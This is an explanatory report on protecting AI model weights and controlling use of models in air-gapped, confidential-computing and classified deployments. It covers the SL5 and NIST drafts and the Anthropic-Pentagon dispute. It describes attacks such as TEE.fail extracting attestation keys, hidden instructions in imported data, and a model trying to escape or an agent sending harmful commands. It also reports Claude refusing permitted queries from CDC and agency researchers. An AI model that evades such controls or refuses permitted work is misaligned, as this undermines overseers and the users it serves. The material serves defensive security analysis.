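Engineers on an air-gapped network can't download a software library directly, so they have to wait for it to pass through the staging area. Security updates take the same route, so the network may run software with known flaws for longer than an ordinary one. According to the summary of Edher's talk, a true air gap is impractical for remote research, and Anthropic's approach is a way to protect weights without one. The SL5 design would instead bring researchers into hardened offices.

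Code approval would slow the people who work directly on the weights. The proposal doesn't estimate how long testing and signing will take. If each round took one working day and a researcher needed 20 attempts to get an experiment right, a job that might take an afternoon at an interactive terminal would take four weeks. Such delays would hinder research into the internal workings of models, which some safety researchers rely on to find out what a model is doing. The developer could let people practise on less sensitive models outside the enclave, though what they learn there may not carry over to the strongest model.

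The rules might also make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. Guo and Tomlinson explain that developers want to do this because a single site may not have enough power or cooling, and because several sites can tolerate a failure at one of them. Microsoft has built dedicated fiber links so that separate data centers can train a model together in nearly real time. Under the SL5 draft, however, each enclave must stay within one building and may have no direct network link to another. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

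Sites that train a model jointly must keep exchanging updates to its weights. If they exchange a terabyte every ten seconds, the link between them has to carry 800 gigabits per second, and a thief who controlled it could remove a terabyte of weights in ten seconds. If the link were capped at one megabit per second, a single exchange would take 93 days. A courier who brings a one-terabyte drive every day moves data at an average of about 93 megabits per second, which is much faster than the capped link, but allows only one exchange a day instead of the 8,640 in ordinary training.

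The drafters' only suggestion, a speculative one, is to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts the weights according to its scores. This might work with one exchange a day by courier, because each site could generate attempts between exchanges. Nobody has shown that this would produce a competitive model. If it doesn't, SL5 training has to fit into one building, and anyone who wants to stop it has a single target. A developer could still back up its work by sending checkpoints to another enclave by courier, but a strike might then destroy a day or more of work.

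### What the drafters have not settled

Two of the three open questions that the drafters consider most important for the design are whether private vetting can ever be good enough and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors in series. If such a link can be secured, the courier rule might become unnecessary for training; otherwise, distributed training at SL5 is probably not feasible.

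The remaining question is whether software can reliably detect poisoned data and hidden instructions. The staging area depends on this, but the drafters consider the best current defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Human reviewers add limited protection because they mainly look at what the software has already flagged. An operator could reduce the risk by bringing in less data, but its researchers and models would then have less to work with.

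Smaller questions remain about nearly every layer. The drafters don't say whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An encryptor that fails should block all traffic, which protects the data but cuts off the site, and they haven't worked out what backup would be safe. They have the company's own security chief certify the building, but wonder whether that means much compared with a government inspection. They leave measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to escape for a later version, although they expect many of the defences against states to help.

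The task force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The planned work includes physically testing the components and measuring how well air gaps perform, which may answer some open questions. The draft contains no test results yet, so it is best read as a careful engineering proposal.

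### How NIST's draft differs

NIST SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment. NIST is leaving buildings, power and cooling systems, staff and the wider supply chain to related work. These are largely the subjects that the SL5 drafters put first because they take longest, so the two documents overlap less than their titles suggest.

Guo and Tomlinson start from scientific supercomputers and ask what changes when a similar facility runs AI. Their typical data center has many customers, fetches outside data while it works and answers requests from the internet through a gateway. They recommend that the gateway record queries and answers so that the operator can spot anyone collecting them to build an imitation of the model. Instead of an air gap, they rely mostly on "zero trust", which means repeatedly checking every user, device and request on the assumption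 that an intruder is already inside. They include state-backed spies among the threats but do not specify an attacker's size or budget, so it is hard to say how much protection their measures would provide.

The NIST draft treats physical air gaps as sometimes necessary to keep training data clean and lawful, and limits on the rate of incoming and outgoing data as optional for some high-security sites. The SL5 draft requires both an air gap and a limit on the enclave's outgoing data. The two drafts are more similar on hardware. Both call for machines to verify their own software at startup, and both favour confidential computing.

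The difference is clearest for training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept or alter traffic on the long links between data centers, but treat this as a risk to manage. A developer following the NIST draft could keep its fiber connections and add protection to them. Under the SL5 draft, the same developer would have to disconnect its training sites from each other and ship data between them on drives.

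## How can a protected model serve users outside the sealed area?

The SL5 draft assumes that most of a protected model's users work inside the sealed network. But emergency services, banks and government offices elsewhere may want to use a model that its developer considers too valuable or too dangerous to hand over. An operator can build a guarded site that lets only questions in and only answers out, or a developer can run the model inside protected hardware, even in a building that someone else controls.

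### A question sent to a guarded site

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models. Each site would have strictly separated internal zones, with data diodes to control which way data can move. A typical data diode is a fiber-optic link with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. A single diode cannot carry both questions and answers, so an operator can use two, on separate paths.

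Suppose an emergency planner asks the model how to evacuate a flooded town. In a site built from these parts, the question could travel like this:

1. It reaches an outer zone, which checks who sent it, gives it a number and puts the text into a fixed format.
2. A diode carries it into the site. No data can leave along this path, even if an intruder controls the machines at both ends.
3. An inner zone checks the format and length again, then passes the question to the zone that holds the weights, where a fixed program runs the model.
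4. The answer goes to an exit zone, which checks that it belongs to a numbered question and is not too long.
5. A second diode carries the answer out, and the outer zone sends it to the planner. No commands can enter along this path.

A real site might divide the work differently from this example, but the benefit comes from separating the path in from the path out. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the program that reads questions can send data straight back over an ordinary two-way cable. With two diodes, the intruder also has to take over the model's zone and the exit zone, with little feedback about which attempts worked.

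Diodes make communication more awkward because most internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, and a one-way link can't carry that confirmation. The sender has to add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, or send everything more than once. A diode also doesn't check whether outgoing data is an answer or a piece of the weights, so the site would still need something like the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data.

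### What formal verification adds

RAND wants the zones to communicate through formally verified protocols. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. To verify one formally, engineers specify exactly what it must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the design always complies, usually with software that checks every step of the proof.

Testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof, which can cover every case at once. A 64-bit message label has 2^64 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish.

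But a proof covers only what it states. Suppose it shows that the exit zone releases nothing except text of up to 4,000 characters in reply to a numbered question. An intruder could still make the model's program write out pieces of the weights as text without breaking that rule. The proof also doesn't cover a bribed guard or a radio signal that leaks through the wall.

Proofs become much harder as software grows, which is probably one reason RAND wants as few features as possible and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. Verification may also be why the software is fixed, since any change to a verified program could invalidate its proof. If somebody finds a flaw after the site opens, the operator must either keep running the flawed program or stop while engineers repair it and prove it again.

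RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Even during a flood, the model might be unable to look up which roads are under water, so an emergency planner would have to include that in the question.

RAND says these sites can be built today with proven technologies. This is much more optimistic than its 2024 judgment that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it concerns a narrower task. An inference site can run the same program for years, while the SL5 draft has to accommodate researchers who write new code every day. RAND still asks for detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the evidence is about the individual parts, and nobody has yet tested a complete site by attacking it.

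### A question sent to a model on a bank's own server

Protected hardware allows a model to run outside the developer's building. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, call this approach confidential inference and set out design principles for it in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). It usually involves three parties: the model's owner, the user, and the company that runs the machines. The owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the user wants to hide the questions and answers.

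Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the data must be decrypted before a chip can calculate with it. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data aren't yet practical for large models. Confidential computing therefore decrypts the weights and questions only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Engineers also call a TEE a secure enclave, but it is a feature of a computer, unlike the guarded weight enclaves in the SL5 draft.

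NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, has published a reference architecture for running a developer's secret model this way on a customer's machines. It is a vendor's description of what its own products can do. According to NVIDIA, the arrangement lets a bank use the model without sending its data to the developer or receiving a readable copy of the model.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps that take place before anyone asks the model a question. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The bank starts that software in a TEE on its own server. The hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report that includes both the hash and the number,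 so that the bank cannot reuse an old report. The verifier compares the report with approved values. If everything matches, a key service sends the key to the TEE, which decrypts the weights.

A bank employee can now ask the model to check a loan contract. With end-to-end encryption, one of the options in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the employee's computer checks the attestation report and encrypts the question so that the server can pass it along but only the TEE can read it. On chips that support confidential computing, the processor's TEE decrypts the question and encrypts it again before sending it to the AI chip. The AI chip then decrypts it in its own protected memory. The answer returns along the same route. The developer cannot see the contract or the answer, so it cannot monitor for misuse as it would on its own service.

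### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip with known settings has loaded a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. An approved program might contain a bug that lets someone take it over with a cleverly written question, or a hidden function that copies the weights out.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code. Inspection alone isn't enough, because the finished program may differ from the inspected code. If only the developer builds the program, the bank can't be sure it doesn't leak the bank's data, and if only the bank builds it, the developer can't be sure it doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore prefer a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program from the same source code and checks that the results are identical.

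NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* asks for less. It says the parties do not need unrestricted access to each other's code and can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. It adds that deployments with high security needs may still require source review or an outside audit. A model worth stealing should probably have one of these checks, since a signature shows who approved a program but not whether they reviewed it carefully.

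Even after the developer replaces a program that has a serious flaw, the old version produces a valid report. An attacker could start that version, exploit the flaw and read the weights. To prevent this, the developer has to withdraw the old version's permission to receive keys on every key service that holds them.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a single check at startup, which avoids delaying each request. But that check won't reveal an attacker who takes over the program later. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also says its design for containerised software does not cover application flaws, attacks that shut a service down, or network and storage security outside the protected hardware.

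### Who holds the keys

A confidential inference system may keep a model's encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker protection, so security depends on the key that unlocks them, which is perhaps 256 bits long. A data transfer limit of one megabit per second would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights by 93 days, but the theft of the key by only about a quarter of a millisecond. A thief can also copy the encrypted file now and keep it for years, hoping to get the key later or to benefit from a breakthrough in codebreaking.

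The location of the key service is therefore one of the most important choices in the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

- **The cloud company's key service.** This is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could technically do so too.
- **A key service on the developer's own machine.** The cloud company no longer controls the keys, but requests for them have to cross an outside network. The developer must also build a secure key service and check attestation reports correctly, and both are hard to do well.
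- **A key service inside the TEE.** The key originates in the protected hardware and never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, although it is difficult to build on some current systems.

One suggestion for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That could work well for a server that starts once a month, but it would be a nuisance for a service that adds and removes machines all day.

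In NVIDIA's sequence, the developer loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA promises that the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the model's owner controls the key service, and only software rules protect it, that party can technically decrypt any weights it obtains. In the bank's case, whether the developer keeps exclusive control depends on who administers the key service and whether hardware protects it from the building's owners.

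### Physical attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing assumes that an attacker may control every machine and network outside the TEE. It protects much less well against someone who can open the machine. SecurityWeek reports that in October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protections in Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The memory is encrypted, but the encryption is predictable enough for the recordings to reveal secrets.

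The attack uses a cheap device, which costs about $1,000 according to Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's blog. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes, though it also requires control of the core of the operating system.

The secrets included the keys that sign attestation reports, which the researchers extracted even from "fully updated machines in trusted status," according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist, and a key service that accepts the report will release the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also showed that they could use stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's attestation and run AI work without any TEE protection. Because the protection of NVIDIA's chip relies on the processor beside it, they did not have to break the chip itself.

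This matters more when the server is on the bank's premises than when it is in a large cloud. In the cloud, an attacker has to get a person into the server hall and take over the operating system. The bank already owns its server, runs the operating system and employs the people who open the case. Even if the bank has no wish to steal the model, a thief can bribe its technician. The attack therefore needs only ordinary access at the bank, and NVIDIA's design is meant to give customers that access.

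Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that are protected against physical attack, and processors that a $1,000 device can defeat do not meet that requirement. An operator can compensate with guards, cameras and sealed cabinets, but it then has to trust whoever runs them.

Two attacks related to TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks before it, though they worked only on an older type of memory. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their own low-level code, which could have let an attacker load a malicious version. Manufacturers can often repair flaws like this one, but the repair protects the weights only if the key service refuses machines that have not installed it.

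Less is known about the AI chips themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works from incomplete public information. The researchers studied one open-source component directly, ran experiments to find weaknesses, and speculated about the parts they could not reach. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or radio emissions, and that secret designs make this hard for outsiders to investigate. If few people can examine a chip, a short list of published attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

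### How the designs compare

Confidential inference works differently in a cloud and on a customer's premises, so the table lists them separately.

| | RAND's guarded site | Confidential inference in a cloud | Sealed model on a customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Emergency services, national security agencies, pilot projects | Potentially the general public | One organisation's staff and software |
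| Updates | Slow, because the software is fixed | Fairly quick for new weights, slower for new software | Similar, but the customer also has to maintain the machines |
| Who needs to be trusted | The site's builders, staff and suppliers | Chip makers, and the cloud company's physical security | Chip makers, and the customer's physical security |
| Readiness in 2026 | A design awaiting a prototype | Products on sale, with known weaknesses | A vendor's template that has been through validation tests |

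Confidential inference can serve far more people because it needs no special building and slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA claims that its chips keep up to 98% of their unprotected performance. That is a vendor's best case, and tasks that move a lot of data between the processor and the AI chip slow down more. NVIDIA's current high-end chips can be protected together in groups of up to eight, so a model of several terabytes may not fit.

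Updates are also easier. The program inside the TEE can be a general-purpose loader that runs many models, so a developer can often replace the weights without changing the program. Changing the program requires another audit, another build and new conditions for releasing keys, but this is still much less work than a new formal proof. However, the program is larger than RAND's minimal one and the developer changes it more often, so it is more likely to contain undiscovered flaws.

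Adoption gives some idea of how ready confidential computing is. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium in which 18% of organisations already used it in production and 57% were piloting it. The consortium is an industry group that promotes the technology, and the figures cover all uses, not only AI. NVIDIA names Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use its version to protect model weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes validation on one class of Dell server with AMD processors, whose protections TEE.fail defeated.

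Not every AI chip supports confidential computing. Google's TPUs, on which Anthropic runs some of its models, did not yet support it in late 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. If a developer serves the same model on several kinds of chip, a thief can target the least protected chip.

An operator who needs better security soon may get more from ordinary measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and describes them as feasible within six to 12 months. These controls would not stop a state, but a TEE would not either if the state could recruit a technician in the building.

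The two approaches can also work together. Inside a guarded site, walls and staff rules would make it hard to attach a device to the memory, while a TEE would keep an administrator or a hacked operating system from reading the weights. Outside such a site, the developer has to assume that a determined customer, or a thief with a customer's access, may eventually extract the model. The developer might send customers an older or less capable model whose loss it could tolerate, and keep its strongest one at a site it guards itself.

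## Who prevents misuse when a model runs on a customer's or a classified network?

Even if no thief can reach a model, its authorized users can still misuse it. An intelligence analyst might ask it to compile a file on a former spouse, or the head of an agency might order files on thousands of political opponents. Whether anyone outside the agency finds out depends mostly on who operates the model and its safeguards.

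An AI company can host the model itself, as it does for the public. It can also operate the model inside a cloud reserved for a government or a large customer, or hand over a copy that the customer runs alone, in the strictest case behind an air gap. Contracts vary, but control usually divides like this:

| | Provider hosts the model | Provider operates it in the customer's cloud | Customer runs it alone behind an air gap |
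|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The provider | Either or both, depending on the contract | The customer |
| Who can change the safeguards | The provider, at any time | The provider, by whatever route the customer allows | The customer, except for refusals trained into the model |
| Who can cut off access | The provider, almost at once | The customer, and the provider if it keeps technical control | The customer; the provider can only withhold newer models |
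| Who would learn of abuse | The provider's monitoring staff | The customer, and provider staff with clearance to read flagged requests | The customer's own inspectors, or nobody |

A provider that hosts its own model has the most ways to intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in, and makes users accept a usage policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. This is the company's own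 account, but Anthropic probably needed some view of how people were using the model to do this.

### The case for running a model alone

Many customers don't want an AI company to see what they ask. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It objects that cloud providers can see all their clients' queries, which can themselves be secret. For example, a military planner who asks about the tides at a particular beach could reveal a planned landing there.

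A customer that runs its own model keeps its data on its own network and can keep working if the provider withdraws its service. The report's reasons for doing this include the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT, data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, and the risk of relying on a foreign company for intelligence work.

The US Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the work, according to the Viggh and Tsagaratos record, so the report reflects a likely customer's perspective. Its argument about visibility is strong. An air gap protects less against hidden instructions in documents the customer brings in and hidden biases in the model, two other dangers the report raises. Isolation would make it harder for a model hijacked by such instructions to send anything out, but it wouldn't remove a model's biases. The customer can, however, test one fixed version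 of the model for as long as it likes.

Running a model in isolation sometimes takes very little special software. IDA, a research organisation that works for the US government, offers OnPrem.LLM, a standalone tool for running language models inside air-gapped networks. It can extract information from reports or answer questions about a user's own documents with as few as three lines of code. IDA promises "no risk of data leakage." That claim is too strong, because an employee can still carry the answers out of the building.

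Military users have a further reason to avoid distant servers. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that edge AI, which runs on the device that collects the data, can act in real time and is less exposed to contested networks. For example, a drone can't use a model in a data center if its radio link is jammed.

### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security agencies, since March 2025. The models reached the government through partners, and Open's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* names the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic had about as little control over the models as if it had given the department a copy to run on an isolated computer.

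According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, monitoring software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but the software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It can update the model only by training a replacement, which the cloud companies and the department test before use. In another court filing, the company said it had no "kill switch," Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

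Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual. If an official had broken it, Anthropic would not have known unless somebody told the company.

A company without logs has to rely on conversations to learn how its model is used, and one such conversation became evidence against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor that supports the department, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

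After a model is delivered, the remaining protection against misuse comes mostly from its training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on an air-gapped network. But unless confidential computing hides the weights, the customer could retrain the model to refuse less. Refusals also depend on what the model can tell from the request, so an analyst who wants a file on a former spouse may get one by describing the person as a suspect.

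The customer's own inspectors can catch that analyst if they read the logs. They protect much less well against abuse that their superiors have ordered, which is where an outside provider's view would matter most.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new department platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

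Amodei argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. People would need enormous amounts of time to combine these records, but AI could automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

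The Pentagon refused to give a vendor any veto over lawful operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk," excluding it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

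After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some departments, including the Pentagon. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) cites sources who said it could take three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks. The Pentagon had full power to cut off access, but doing so quickly would have hurt the Pentagon itself.

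### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the day before that the company would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different way of enforcing them.

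| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | In the cloud only, with no models on edge devices |
| Who runs the safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but has no access to the monitoring after delivery | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Company staff | Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, but only supplies models and responds to feedback | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
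| Permitted uses | Anthropic refused an "all lawful uses" clause | "All lawful purposes," with further conditions |
| What the company rules out | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions |

OpenAI says it also refused to supply models without safety training. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. This covers the gap in the law that Amodei had described. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

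The published clauses are weaker than OpenAI's summary in places. They forbid the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so the ban doesn't apply where none of these requires it. OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed. The weapons clause supports this by citing a directive with its date. But the surveillance clauses cite statutes by name and refer to "applicable laws," and the published wording doesn't exclude later changes to those laws.

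It's also unclear how consistent OpenAI has been about technical safeguards. The trade publication Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, but OpenAI says it was and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. "Guardrails" and "safeguards" may refer to different things here, such as contract terms in one case and filtering software in the other.

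Among Anthropic's other competitors, xAI had signed an agreement with the department by late February and Google was close to one, according to Common Dreams. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits similar to Anthropic's.

### Whether a provider's safeguards would work

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means to do either. OpenAI describes itself as having more control over its system than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, because it can update the classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. The Pentagon accepted this degree of technical control from OpenAI, although it had called such control a threat when it wrongly attributed it to Anthropic.

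In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the government's business, so his judgment needs some independent support.

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the weapon itself. This is convincing for a drone that has to work when an enemy jams its radio. But a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle receive targets from a model in the cloud, so keeping the model there helps but probably isn't enough on its own.

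Surveillance is harder to detect. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match two lists of phone locations and name anyone who appears on both. A classifier can scan the request, but the request may not show whether the phones belong to Americans, how the agency got the data, or whether a court approved the search. An operator could also divide a large surveillance programme into thousands of ordinary-looking requests.

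Somebody also has to read what the classifier flags. Suppose an agency sends a million prompts a day, ten of them abusive. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would produce about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them real. Reading them at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for 11 people with security clearances. A handful of cleared researchers could not do that alone, but they could check a sample or focus on the highest-scoring alerts, which would still be far more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov.

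OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the reviewers found a serious breach. It also controls the safety software, so it could presumably block some requests sooner, but its statement doesn't describe how that would work during a military operation.

### When a safeguard counts as a risk

A commander may reasonably worry that a model will refuse an order at a bad moment. Thayer (2026) raises this concern for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses.

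Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts under two different laws and got opposite results. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

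On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

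According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two earlier episodes. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would break its terms. The government feared that people could die if a model refused requests during a mission. The California court gave less weight to similar evidence. It described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using the commercial Claude instead of a government version, and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

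The appeals ruling matters most for isolated networks. Where an AI company has no logs and no connection, trained refusals are almost the only safeguard it can leave in place. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat those refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier. Companies that want defense work would then have a reason to remove them, and the department's own rules and inspectors would have to do more to prevent misuse.

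In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

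### What remains secret

The lawsuits and the companies' statements have made an unusual amount public about AI on classified networks, but mostly about the rules rather than what happens in practice. OpenAI has published only the contract clauses it considers relevant, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses qualify them. OpenAI doesn't say in its statement where the logs are, whether the classifiers block forbidden requests or only flag them, how quickly it can update them on a classified network, or how many cleared employees take part. It is also unclear who in the department, if anyone, reads the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

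Cleared company staff are also only a limited substitute for outside oversight. An OpenAI researcher who found an abuse could tell cleared colleagues or an official watchdog but could not lawfully give classified details to a newspaper, so the public might never hear of it.

### Choosing users instead of a location

A developer worried about one dangerous ability can keep hosting the model and limit who can use that ability. This suits cybersecurity, where an engineer maintaining a program and a criminal attacking it may send identical requests to find its flaws.

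OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to a September 2026 Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in April with its Mythos model, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work under the name Project Glasswing and later extended to government partners.

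The right safeguards depend on who is using the model. Safeguards meant for the general public had blocked some questions from public health researchers at the CDC, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to allow uses that fitted the agency's mission and expertise.

When the developer still hosts the model, it can monitor approved users, close accounts and tighten the rules without having to recall copies of the model. But it has to know who its users are and rely on them to protect their accounts. If each approved organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one will in a given year is about 18% with 20 organisations and nearly 100% with 1,000. OpenAI's monitoring will therefore matter more as it carries out its plan to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities.

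An intelligence agency may qualify for the list and still insist on running the model on its own isolated network. The developer then can't monitor the agency's use or close its account, so it has to decide before delivery whether it trusts the agency with the model at all.

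## What does isolation achieve when the system inside is an agent with tools?

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an AI agent can act on its own output before anyone reads it, for example by running a program, logging in to an account or sending a request to a website. Each of these abilities makes the agent more useful but also adds a connection through the barrier that isolates it.

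Defences against theft only partly protect against a misbehaving model, and the SL5 draft has no measures yet aimed at one. The draft's limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of weights, but a harmful command might be only 100 bytes long, and a link limited to one megabit per second can carry 1,250 of those every second. An air gap around the whole network would stop the commands from reaching the outside world, but they could still damage systems inside the network.

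### One repair with three degrees of reach

Suppose a hospital's booking software stops working after an update to an outside package, a piece of ready-made code that the software depends on.

A model that only answers questions has no access to the hospital's software. A programmer has to paste in the error message, try the suggested fix and report what happened. A repair that takes 12 attempts at ten minutes each uses two hours of the programmer's time, but nothing changes at the hospital unless the programmer changes it.

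An agent in a closed test area, usually called a sandbox, can make the 12 attempts itself. It works on a copy of the booking software, with tools for running code and a stored collection of packages, and the programmer only has to check the finished repair. But if the package's maintainers published a fix yesterday and the collection is a month old, the agent can't find the fix and may write a clumsy substitute.

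An agent with internet access can read about the problem, download the correction and, if it has the right password, install it at the hospital. It can also reach every other public website. If it goes wrong, it could publish a faulty package that strangers might install.

As a middle option, the hospital could let the agent download from one package site and block everything else. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes US government guidance from October 16, 2026, that recommends a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for the traffic. This setup would probably suit the repair, as long as the permitted site and the gateway are secure.

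### The incidents of 2026

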